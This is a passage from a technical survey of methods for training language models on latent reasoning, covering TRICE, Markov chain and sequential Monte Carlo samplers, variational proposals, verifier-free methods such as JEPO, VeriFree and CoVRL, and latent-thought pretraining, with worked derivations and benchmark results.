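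On the grapes question, an unaided attempt gives rationale A with the right answer 9% of the time, gives B with the right answer 10% of the time, and fails the other 81%. Suppose the memory starts with a hinted rationale, which is A with probability 0.2. After one update, the probability of A is $0.81 \times 0.2 + 0.09 \approx 0.25$. It is 0.44 after ten updates and 0.47 after twenty, which is the posterior value, and it stays there. The bias from the hint disappears without importance weights, provided the model changes slowly.

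This happens faster when the model succeeds more often. As in rejection sampling, the expected wait for a success is $1/p(y \mid x)$ attempts, and each visit to a question allows only one attempt. In the GSM8K experiment, training visited each question about 86 times. If the model's success rate on a question stayed at 1%, the memory would have a 42% chance of never receiving a new rationale. Each gradient step also changes the model and therefore the posterior, so a slow chain lags behind its target and biases the gradient. Phan and colleagues expect this bias to shrink as accuracy rises and the learning rate falls.

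The chain also works with graded likelihoods. In the original version of the grapes example, where A leads to the cart with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5, the chain would always accept a move from B to A and would accept a move from A to B with probability $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$. Phan and colleagues suggest using graded likelihoods for tasks such as summarization, where $z$ is an outline and the model would almost never reproduce the reference summary word for word.

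### Learning from incorrect rationales

The basic algorithm discards failed attempts. Phan and colleagues use them in a *control variate*, a quantity with an average of zero that they subtract from a noisy estimate. Subtracting it doesn't change the estimate's average, and it reduces the noise if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together.

A suitable quantity is the gradient of the log-probability of a rationale that the model has just written. Its average is zero because probabilities always sum to one:

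$$\sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x) = 0.$$

Write $s(z)$ for the gradient of a rationale's log-probability. If $z'$ is the stored rationale after the update, the new gradient estimate is

$$\hat g = s(z') - \beta\, s(\tilde z).$$

When the candidate is correct, $z'$ and $\tilde z$ are the same text, so the estimate is $(1-\beta)$ times the usual gradient. When the candidate is wrong, the step makes the stored rationale more probable and the failed one less probable.

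Phan and colleagues show that once accuracy is high, the model's probability of answering correctly, $\pi$, is a nearly optimal choice of $\beta$. TRICE estimates $\pi$ from the success rate on the other questions in the batch. Including the question's own result would make $\beta$ depend on the candidate, and the subtracted term would no longer average to zero.

At 90% accuracy, nine updates in ten shrink to a tenth of their usual size, and only the rare failures cause large steps. To estimate the benefit roughly, suppose that correct and incorrect rationales have equally noisy gradients and that the noise is much larger than the average gradient. The variance is then $1 - \pi^2$ times that of the basic estimate. This is a reduction of 1% at 10% accuracy, 25% at 50% and 81% at 90%, and the variance approaches zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy on the training set. Failures carry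 little information early in training because most of the model's rationales are failures.

Recent reinforcement learning uses a similar subtraction. *SERA* (2026) gives the gradient estimate that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* uses in practice, which is equivalent to the average gradient over the correct attempts minus the average over all $N$ attempts. This amounts to rejection sampling with a control variate and $\beta = 1$. The estimate is zero when all attempts fail, so on average it equals the true gradient times $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate. With a 1% success rate and 16 attempts, that factor is only 0.14. Once TRICE's memory holds a correct rationale for such a question, the question contributes fully at every visit, although the rationale may be old. *SERA* instead assigns more attempts to questions with low success rates.

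*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines both ideas. Its algorithm samples in stages until it gets a correct response and reuses responses from earlier in training. On mathematics benchmarks, it performed about as well as DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, while generating up to 4.2 times fewer responses.

### Results on BIG-Bench Hard and GSM8K

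Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, using *prompt tuning*, which trains only a sequence of vectors placed before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors started out as an encoded prompt with a few worked examples. In most runs, the model had generated the rationales in these examples itself, and they only had to reach the right answer.

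BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. In this experiment, most tasks had 150 training and 100 test questions. The table gives test accuracy in percent with greedy decoding.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no rationales | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Training on human-written rationales | not tested | 58.6 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts per question | 64.6 | 77.9 |
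| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE with control variate, human-written starting examples | 76.7 | 77.7 |

TRICE with the control variate beat STaR on 24 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so a few unusual tasks don't explain the difference. It also found a correct rationale for almost every training question, while STaR found none for about 8% of the questions on BIG-Bench Hard and 20% on GSM8K. But STaR had been adapted to prompt tuning and, on BIG-Bench Hard, to very small training sets, which made it easy to memorize a single set of rationales. On 19 of the tasks, STaR's final training loss was below 0.01, so it could reproduce those rationales almost exactly.

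On BIG-Bench Hard, training the model to answer directly, without rationales, scored 70.4%. That was higher than TRICE without the control variate and only 2.4 points below TRICE with it. Poor starting examples also hurt TRICE on some tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% when it started from the model's own examples and 59% when it started from human ones, compared with 49% for direct answers. The memory can't help much if the model almost never produces a correct rationale.

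On GSM8K, rejection sampling scored 3.2 points higher than the comparable version of TRICE, and 4.7 points higher (87.0% against 82.3%) when the model took the most common answer among 40 samples. Phan and colleagues' conclusion that TRICE outperforms direct tuning, STaR and rejection sampling on these benchmarks is therefore wrong about rejection sampling on GSM8K. TRICE and rejection sampling had the same computing budget per step, since rejection sampling used a quarter as many questions and made four attempts at each. TRICE reached high training accuracy much faster. Rejection sampling may have scored higher in the end because TRICE's memory adds little on questions the model usually solves. At a success rate of 70%, four attempts include at least one success 99% of the time, and those rationales are all newly sampled.

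Phan and colleagues did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning, and none of these numbers measure it. In one of their examples, the model had to find the length of Samantha's last name, which is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. If Bobbie's last name lost two letters, it would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's. The model counted five letters in "Grey" instead of four and then did not add back the two letters, and the errors canceled to give the correct answer, 7. The Markov chain accepts this rationale as it would any other that reaches the correct answer. Correct answers from faulty reasoning were much rarer on GSM8K than on the multiple-choice tasks, where guessing is easier.

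### Why reweighted wake-sleep failed

Phan and colleagues tried *reweighted wake-sleep* before using a Markov chain. This method samples several rationales for each question from a proposal distribution, rescales their importance weights to sum to one, and fine-tunes both the model and the proposal on the weighted rationales. With this method, the rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty.

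The rationales shrank because importance weights tend to be smaller for longer texts. For a correct rationale of $T$ tokens, the weight is

$$w(z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})}{q(z_t \mid x, y, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})}.$$

The average logarithm of this product over rationales drawn from $q$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $p$ is the prior, so every token at which the two distributions differ lowers the typical weight. If the typical ratio is 0.97 per token, a correct 50-token rationale gets about 4.6 times the weight of a correct 100-token one, or 82% of the total if they are the only two. Training then makes short rationales more likely under both the model and the proposal, and the same thing happens in the next batch.

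Careful initialization and tuning of the learning rate sometimes prevented the collapse, but the proposal then wrote what the model would have written without being given the answer and added the correct answer at the end. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The proposal misread the increase, calculated a profit of −$10,000, and then gave the correct answer of $70,000. The model's own rationale was almost identical but ended with −$10,000.

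Phan and colleagues measured this in one run as the KL divergence from the proposal to the prior. It was about 0.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm) before the answer section and about 42.5 nats within it. The model would typically write the proposal's reasoning with about half the probability that the proposal did. It would write the pasted answer with less than a billionth of a billionth of the proposal's probability, because the proposal had learned to copy the answer instead of reasoning toward it.

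Importance weights should give pasted rationales almost no influence on training, but the rescaling probably prevented this. A rationale with a wrong answer has zero weight, so if the only correct rationales in a batch are pasted ones, they receive all the weight after rescaling, however small their original weights. *Weave of Formal Thought* (2026), which uses reweighted wake-sleep to choose which formal tokens to keep in a text, counts the constant total weight as an advantage because the training signal never fades. With free-form rationales, the constant total also means that bad samples can train the model at full strength.

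In TRICE, the model writes candidate rationales without seeing the answer, so it can't copy the answer into them. However, a rationale written with a hint at the start of training can stay in memory for a long time if the question is hard.

More recent work has confirmed that showing a model the answer changes how it reasons. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), about 36% of rationales stated the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning when the model could not see the answer, compared with 45% to 49% when it could. Models trained on rationales written with the answer visible produced longer reasoning at test time and scored worse. Instructing the model to ignore the answer may not help. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that this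 instruction tied the reasoning to the answer even more strongly.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) adds a check that keeps a rationale from an answer-conditioned model only if the ordinary model produces the correct answer when given the question and that rationale. This would probably reject the rationale about Josh's house, whose reasoning leads to −$10,000, but could accept one that states the answer early. Zhou and colleagues have also trained answer-conditioned proposals, with better results than the 2023 attempt.

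### Later Markov chain and sequential Monte Carlo methods

TRICE starts each candidate from scratch, which is wasteful when success is rare. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) starts from an expert's worked solution and changes it step by step into text the model is more likely to write. At each step, the current text is cut at a random point, and the model writes a new ending with the expert solution in its prompt. A Metropolis–Hastings test then determines whether the new version replaces the old one. The target is the model's own distribution restricted to correct solutions, the same posterior as in TRICE. However, the method needs worked solutions, not just answers.

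The experiments only approximated this test. To save computation, Karan and colleagues accepted a new version whenever the model assigned it a higher probability than the old one. A chain with this rule moves toward the most probable solution instead of sampling from the posterior. For the grapes question, it would switch from A to B, which is slightly more probable (0.10 against 0.09), and never switch back. Between 4% and 6% of the finished solutions were still wrong.

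The rewritten solutions were still good training data. On difficult MATH problems, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 31.5% before training, 24.3% after fine-tuning on the original solutions and 49.5% after fine-tuning on the rewritten ones. GRPO scored 45.7%. It is less certain how much the chain's further steps contributed. In chemistry, a single rewrite by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 61.3% and ten further steps raised this to 66.0%, but on medical questions the two versions scored almost the same (45.7% and 45.8%).

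Another line of work uses Markov chains without an answer key. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduced a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete text to a power such as 4 and rescales, making probable texts even more probable. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on such samples from 500 problems. With ordinary sampling, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 50.8% to 64.3%. Lowering the temperature of the original model gave 68.3% without any training, and the trained model reached 72.2% at the same low temperature. This approach can help only where the model's more probable solutions tend to be correct.

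These chains probably do not reach their target distributions. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, ran the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for 400 steps and found that at high powers it behaved like a greedy search for probable text. They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely, but the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. The power distribution differs from the posterior over rationales, but a chain that rewrites long texts has to explore the same enormous space for either target.

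*Sequential Monte Carlo* builds many partial texts in parallel, and periodically discards those with low weights and copies those with high weights. Using it to sample rationales from the posterior requires an estimate of how promising each partial rationale is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains functions to provide this estimate. For question answering, the ideal function would give the probability of reaching the correct answer from the text so far. Computing that probability exactly requires the same sum over continuations that makes the posterior hard to sample one token at a time.

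Sequential Monte Carlo has been more common at inference time than for sampling rationales during training. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) cites a 2024 reinforcement-learning method that uses it inside an EM loop, but describes such methods as hard to adapt to long reasoning. Uneven weights are one obstacle, as they were in reweighted wake-sleep. Talwar and colleagues tested *Power-SMC* (2026), a sampler for the power distribution, with 64 parallel texts. Within 64 tokens, the weights were so uneven that the texts were worth only about eight independent samples, and by the end the surviving texts had only six distinct beginnings.

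## Variational training with a learned posterior

A Markov chain has to find a good rationale for each question separately, so when every attempt at a question fails, rationales found for other questions don't help. An alternative is to train a second model, on all the questions, to write rationales given both the question and the answer. What it learns from questions the first model can solve may carry over to those the first model can't.

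This approach uses *variational inference*, which fits a tractable distribution to a posterior that can't be computed. It trains two distributions. The *reasoner*, $p_\theta(z \mid x)$, sees only the question and is the model people will eventually use. The *proposal*, $q_\phi(z \mid x, y)$, also sees the answer and only supplies rationales during training. Phan and colleagues trained such a pair in 2023 with reweighted wake-sleep, but their proposal ended up pasting the answers into its rationales. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tried the approach again with much longer rationales and got better results.

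### What the two terms of the bound do

The ELBO favors proposals that make the answer likely while staying close to what the reasoner would have written unaided. Here are three possible proposals for the grapes question:

| Proposal | Average log-likelihood of the answer | KL divergence from the reasoner | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.11 | 2.30 | −2.41 |
| A 80%, B 20% | −0.22 | 1.66 | −1.89 |
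| The posterior (A 47%, B 53%) | −0.41 | 1.25 | −1.66 |

The likelihood alone would pick the proposal that always writes A, but the KL divergence gives that proposal the lowest ELBO of the three.

In the simplest version of the method, the proposal writes one rationale per question. The reasoner fine-tunes on that rationale and on the correct answer after it. The proposal gets a reinforcement-learning update, with this reward:

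$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \log \frac{q_\phi(z \mid x, y)}{p_\theta(z \mid x)}.$$

Zhou and colleagues changed both updates.

### Drawing several rationales at once

With a poor proposal, the single-rationale bound is loose, and raising it may do little for the marginal likelihood. Drawing $K$ rationales and averaging their importance weights before taking the logarithm gives a tighter bound:

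$$\mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w(z_k)\right], \qquad w(z) = \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)}{q_\phi(z \mid x, y)}.$$

With $K = 1$ this is the ordinary ELBO. Each weight is an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, and averaging several reduces the noise, which brings the expected logarithm closer to the log marginal likelihood from below. For the proposal that writes A 80% of the time, the bound is −1.89 with one rationale, −1.80 with two and −1.70 with eight, compared with a log marginal likelihood of −1.66.

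The gradient for the reasoner is a weighted form of fine-tuning:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w(z_k)}{\sum_j w(z_j)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_k, y \mid x)\right].$$

If the proposal samples one A and one B, their weights are 0.1125 and 0.5, so A gets 18% of the update and B gets 82%. B gets a larger share because the proposal samples it less often than the posterior would.

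Reweighted wake-sleep gives the reasoner the same update, so it has the same problem with long texts. Zhou and colleagues found that the log of the ratio $p_\theta(z \mid x) / q_\phi(z \mid x, y)$ correlates strongly with rationale length. They therefore raise the ratio to the power $1/L$ for a rationale of $L$ tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. Rationales of 50 and 100 tokens that both have a mean per-token ratio of 0.97 then get the same factor, 0.97.

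This lowers the variance but introduces a bias that can be large. Suppose A and B are each 20 tokens long and the proposal again writes A 80% of the time. With the per-token ratio, A would make up about 87% of the effective training data in the long run, compared with 80% with no correction and 47% under the posterior. The adjusted weight depends mostly on how often a rationale leads to the right answer and hardly at all on how likely the reasoner is to write it. How close the effective training data is to the posterior therefore depends mostly on the proposal.

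The other factor in the weight, the likelihood of a correct answer, also needs an estimate when an answer has many acceptable wordings. One method picks an acceptable wording at random, computes its probability and multiplies by the number of acceptable wordings. Another has the reasoner answer several times after the rationale and counts the correct answers. If there are ten acceptable wordings and the reasoner is right half the time, formulas from Zhou and colleagues give a worst-case variance for a single draw of 2.25 for the first method and 0.25 for the second. One version of their training method uses the second estimate, with eight answers per rationale. Another version uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the reference answer and needs no checker.

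### Forward and reverse KL for the proposal

Raising the ELBO with the reasoner fixed lowers $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior})$, the *reverse* KL divergence. The proposal learns from its own rationales. Early in training it uses the answer poorly, and the easiest way to make the answer likely is to leak it into the rationale. Zhou and colleagues report unexpected behavior in pilot experiments with this objective but give no numbers.

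They switched to the *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior} \,\|\, q)$, which penalizes different errors. The proposal that always produces A has a reverse divergence of only 0.75, because the posterior often produces A too. Its forward divergence is infinite, because it never produces B, which has nonzero probability under the posterior.

Minimizing the forward divergence amounts to supervised fine-tuning of the proposal on rationales from the posterior. The procedure for approximating this is:

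1. The reasoner writes $M$ rationales from the question alone.
2. It answers several times after each one, and the fraction of correct answers becomes that rationale's weight.
3. The program rescales the weights to sum to one.
4. The proposal, with the correct answer in its prompt, fine-tunes on the weighted rationales.

The reasoner generated these rationales without the answer in its input, so it couldn't have copied the answer into them. The proposal learns which lines of reasoning would have led to a given answer, and its training is more stable because its data do not depend on its own early mistakes. But if all $M$ rationales for a question fail, the proposal gets no training signal from that question, as in rejection sampling, and can help with it only by generalizing from other questions.

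Zhou and colleagues compare the two KL directions only indirectly, by testing the forward-KL method against *reinforcement learning teachers*, an earlier method that trains a model to explain known answers. Its reward closely resembles the reverse-KL reward above. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the checker-free version of the forward-KL method averaged 49.0% over five mathematics benchmarks, and the teacher method averaged 47.6%. This is weak evidence for the forward direction because the methods also differ in other ways.

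### Experiments with two models

All the training problems came from Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a set of 16,710 mathematics and programming problems. Each comes with a long reasoning trace from one of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview. Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a reasoner on these traces and trained a separate proposal from the same starting model. They then sampled eight rationales per problem from the proposal and trained the final reasoner on the one with the highest weight, together with the original trace.

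The table shows average accuracy in percent for the checker-free version. "Mathematics" covers five benchmarks, and "other" covers three levels of a programming benchmark and two sets of science and general-knowledge questions. The version that counted correct answers scored within about a percentage point of these figures where both results are available.

| Starting model | | Before training | Original traces only | Variational method |
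|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 21.4 | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| | Other | 18.3 | 40.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 33.3 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| | Other | 27.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 37.0 | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| | Other | 32.5 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 43.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| | Other | 47.1 | 66.3 | 67.9 |

Most of the improvement over the starting models came from training on the traces of stronger models. The variational method added another one to five points. Both the variational method and the baseline that used only the original traces beat General-Reasoner-4B, a model trained by GRPO with another model as verifier (41.5% on mathematics).

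The final reasoner was trained on two rationales per problem and the baseline on one, but an ablation on the 4B model shows that the extra data doesn't explain the gain. When the extra rationales came from the initial reasoner instead of the proposal, accuracy on mathematics fell from 55.7% (in the version that counts correct answers) to 48.2%. That is lower than with the original traces alone, so showing the answer to the model that writes the rationales clearly helped.

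However, the proposal may be conditioned on much more than an answer. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the question is which kind of figure is an equiangular parallelogram. The hint is a complete written solution that defines all the options, rules out the wrong ones and ends with the letter for "rectangle". The rationale then goes through every option as if the answer were not yet known. A dataset with only short answers would give the proposal less information.

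The main experiments also depart from the multi-trace bound by keeping one rationale per problem. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using all eight rationales with their weights gave 45.4% accuracy on mathematics, compared with 43.7% for the single best rationale and 40.4% for the original traces. Using the plain probability of the reference answer in the weights, without adjusting for the answer's length, gave 43.0%. Accuracy improved as $K$ rose from 1 to 32.

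In another test, the proposal trained on about 15,700 problems and then generated rationales for 1,000 others. The resulting reasoner did about as well as when the proposal had trained on the same problems (45.7% against 45.4%). This supports the main argument for a learned proposal, that it can generalize to new questions.

Three differences could explain why this method avoided the collapse seen in 2023. The per-token ratio removes the advantage of short rationales, and the proposal trains on rationales written without the answer. Training also lasted only one round, so a bad proposal and a bad reasoner had little chance to reinforce each other. It is not known whether the method stays stable over many rounds.

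### Using the reasoner as its own proposal

Training a second large model takes a lot of compute. The alternative is to let the reasoner write rationales from the question alone and score each one by $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, the probability the reasoner assigns to the reference answer given the question and that rationale. To compute this score, the program appends the reference answer to the rationale and runs the model once, so it needs no checker or sampled answer.

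LaTRO, from *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners* (2024), was an early method of this kind, and it outperformed both the original models and supervised fine-tuning in its authors' experiments. JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), from Tang and colleagues, and VeriFree followed in 2025. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced VeriFree a few months before several of them worked on the two-model method. In each case the gradient has one part for the rationale and one for the answer:

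$$\text{reward} \times \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \text{answer weight} \times \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

| Method | Reward for the rationale | Answer weight |
|---|---|---|
| LaTRO | $\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$ | 1 |
| JEPO, one sample | $\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ | 1 |
| VeriFree | $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ | $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ |

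In LaTRO, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Tang and colleagues prove that with $\beta = 1$ this objective is an ELBO for a slightly different process, in which the fixed copy generates the rationale and the trained model generates only the answer. The trained model also serves as the proposal distribution for rationales, but it isn't conditioned on the answer.

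JEPO's one-sample bound is loose even when no rationale has a likelihood of zero. If rationale C in the grapes example had a likelihood of 0.001, the log marginal likelihood would be −1.66 and the one-sample bound would be −4.98. JEPO therefore has a multi-sample version that averages the likelihoods of $n$ rationales before taking the logarithm, as in the two-model method. With four samples, the bound rises to −2.80.

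The tighter bound makes the rationale part of the gradient noisier, because all $n$ rationales share the same logarithm. To reduce the noise, Tang and colleagues subtract, for each rationale, the value the logarithm would have without it. They then rescale the result and clip it to between −1 and 1.

VeriFree maximizes the marginal likelihood instead of its logarithm, so it has no bound to tighten. If only one answer string is correct, the probability of that string after a rationale equals the average reward a checker would give. VeriFree therefore has the same objective as training with a checker, but its reward is less noisy. After rationale B, a checker gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, while VeriFree always gives 0.5. Over all the rationales for the grapes question, the variance of the reward falls from 0.154 to 0.095. The remaining variance comes from the choice of rationale.

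*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* also criticizes the fixed answer weight in LaTRO and JEPO. Suppose a rationale concludes that there are 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. With a weight of 1, training teaches the model to write "6" after reasoning that ends in 7. VeriFree gives this example almost no weight, because "6" is improbable after that rationale.

Tang and colleagues ran into the same problem. On short-answer mathematics, a large answer weight led the model to memorize answers regardless of the rationale, and weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best. Their multi-sample version shifts the answer weight toward the better rationales in each group, but the weights always sum to one, so a group with only bad rationales still trains the answer at full strength.

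### Answers that no checker can grade

A language model can compute the probability of any reference answer, including a proof or a legal explanation. For such tasks, the usual alternative is to have another language model judge the trained model's answers. This takes memory and computing time, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In a direct comparison, VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 33.3% before training on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects including law, health and engineering. It scored 47.0% after training with a specialized verifier model and 46.9% after training with VeriFree. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* reports that VeriFree also matched or beat the verifier version on larger models.

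Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on Llama 3.1 models with three kinds of data. On MATH, where a program can check the answers, multi-sample JEPO matched reinforcement learning with that checker on test problems, although its accuracy on training problems was lower. The one-sample version did worse during training. The multi-sample test result on MATH contradicts VeriFree's claim that likelihood bounds of this kind are consistently worse than training with a checker.

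The second dataset had about 22,000 mathematics problems, and the program could not check at least 40% of the answers, such as an inequality that holds for all real numbers. When a language model helped grade the test answers, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with JEPO improved faster than one trained with reinforcement learning and ended slightly higher, especially on problems the program couldn't check. When only the program graded, the JEPO model improved more slowly. A third version used JEPO only when no attempt at a problem earned a reward, and it did well under both kinds of grading.

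The third dataset consisted entirely of proofs. At both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to the test set's reference proofs than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. A large answer weight helped here. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because a rationale for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof. Nobody graded the models' own proofs. Predicting a reference proof better is some evidence of understanding, but the improvement could also come from predicting the proof's wording better.

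The wording of the reference answer affects the score even when answers are short. A model that reasons correctly but tends to write "1.6" gets a low score if the reference answer is "8/5". In the second experiment, reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent without making the reference answers more probable. A good checker accepts all equivalent forms, and Tang and colleagues recommend using one when it is available.

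Long answers cause a separate problem for VeriFree. If each token of a 200-token proof has a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of less than one in a billion, and VeriFree's reward is practically zero. JEPO uses the logarithm of this probability, about −21, which still allows comparisons between rationales. RLPR, another method from 2025, avoids the problem by using the average probability per token.

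### Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning

Writing rationales from the question alone is inefficient when the question is hard, and even a sound rationale may score badly if it leads to a differently worded answer. Writing them only with the answer in view creates a mismatch, because the reasoner must later work without the answer. The KL term in the ELBO also hardly penalizes the proposal for leaving out things the reasoner often writes, so those parts of the reasoner's behavior get little training. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources of rationales so that each makes up for the other's weakness.

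Their method, CoVRL, uses one language model with two prompts. With one prompt the model reasons and then answers. With the other it receives the answer first and then writes the reasoning. The target is a mixture of the two distributions at every token:

$$p'(z_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, q(z_t \mid x, y, z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ is the text so far. Sampling from this mixture directly would mean running both prompts for each new token. CoVRL instead picks one prompt at random for the whole rationale and corrects for the difference with importance weights.

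These weights work better than those of a pure proposal. Before any update, a token from the reasoner has weight $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, q/p$, and a token from the proposal has weight $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, p/q$. Long rationales keep their influence because neither weight can fall below one half and the method applies the weights token by token. The correction is approximate because it ignores the difference between the probabilities of the earlier text under the reasoner and the proposal.

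CoVRL trains the mixture with GRPO, using the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. A KL penalty keeps the mixture close to the reasoner. CoVRL trains the model to produce the reference answer only after rationales that score above average and follow the required format. This largely avoids teaching the model to answer "6", the reference answer, after reasoning that ends in 7.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on general questions, excluding mathematics, and retrained the rival methods with the same data and settings. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, six of them mathematical. The JEPO entry is for the one-sample version. RAVR, from 2025, samples its rationales from the answer-conditioned distribution.

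| Method | Source of rationales | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 37.8 |
| LaTRO | Question only | 44.7 |
| JEPO | Question only | 46.5 |
| VeriFree | Question only | 47.1 |
| RAVR | Question and answer | 47.8 |
| RLPR | Question only | 47.9 |
| CoVRL | Both | 50.2 |

All the methods improved the model a lot, and CoVRL beat the next best by 2.3 points. It came first on every benchmark except GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where three other methods scored higher. The paper does not compare CoVRL with a checker or a verifier model. Each CoVRL training step took 36 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary GRPO.

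CoVRL also improved three other base models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, by 5.4 to 14.0 points. Models already trained to reason gained less, 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B, with lower scores on several mathematics benchmarks. The standard evaluation cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain for these models may have come from learning to finish within that limit.

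Wen and colleagues varied the share of rationales written from the question alone rather than with access to the answer. A 50% share worked best. A 10% share did better than a 90% share, which suggests that access to the answer helped more than practice under test conditions. With the 90% share, rationales became shorter during training.

The form of the reward hardly mattered. Probabilities and log-probabilities, with or without averaging over answer length, all gave between 49.7% and 50.6%. This is evidence against the idea that VeriFree's advantage over JEPO comes from using a probability instead of its logarithm, at least for answers this short.

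The KL penalty mattered most. With its coefficient reduced to 0.1, the two distributions moved far apart and accuracy fell to 27.4%, ten points below the untrained model. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to instability and to the mismatch between training and use. A proposal that exploits the answer would produce the same pattern, because a rationale that gives the answer away earns a high reward but doesn't help the reasoner when it lacks the answer. The higher rewards that answer-conditioned rationales earned throughout training therefore don't show that their reasoning was better.

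## Learning hidden thoughts from ordinary text

The methods so far need questions with known answers, and most writing is not in that form. The probability model still applies if $x$ is a document up to some point, $y$ is the next passage, and $z$ is the thinking that leads from one to the other. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and train a model on the text with the missing thoughts added back. Because computing power for training grows much faster than the supply of human writing, they expect text to become scarce and want models to learn more from each page.

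### Latent thought models

A program cuts each document into chunks of about eight sentences. A language model then reads a chunk and the three chunks before it, and writes the background knowledge and reasoning that the author left out. On one web page, for example, the author says that data need centering before a principal component analysis (a way to find the directions in which data vary most), but barely explains why. The model's inferred thought includes the reason, which is that the variances of uncentered data would reflect the mean instead of the spread.

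The model trains by ordinary next-token prediction on the text and the thoughts together, with each thought placed randomly before or after its chunk of text. When the thought comes first, the model learns to think and then continue the text, so it learns both the prior and the likelihood. When the thought comes second, the model learns to infer the thought from the text it explains, as a proposal does. The same network therefore serves as both the reasoner and the proposal from the previous section.

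In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the thoughts. The student, the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, continued its pretraining on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text from the FineMath collection. Training lasted 8 billion tokens for each method, so most methods repeated their data. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU-STEM is a multiple-choice test on science and mathematics.

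| Training data | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of raw text, no repeats | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.4 | 20.2 | 33.3 |
| Thoughts paired with their chunks | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

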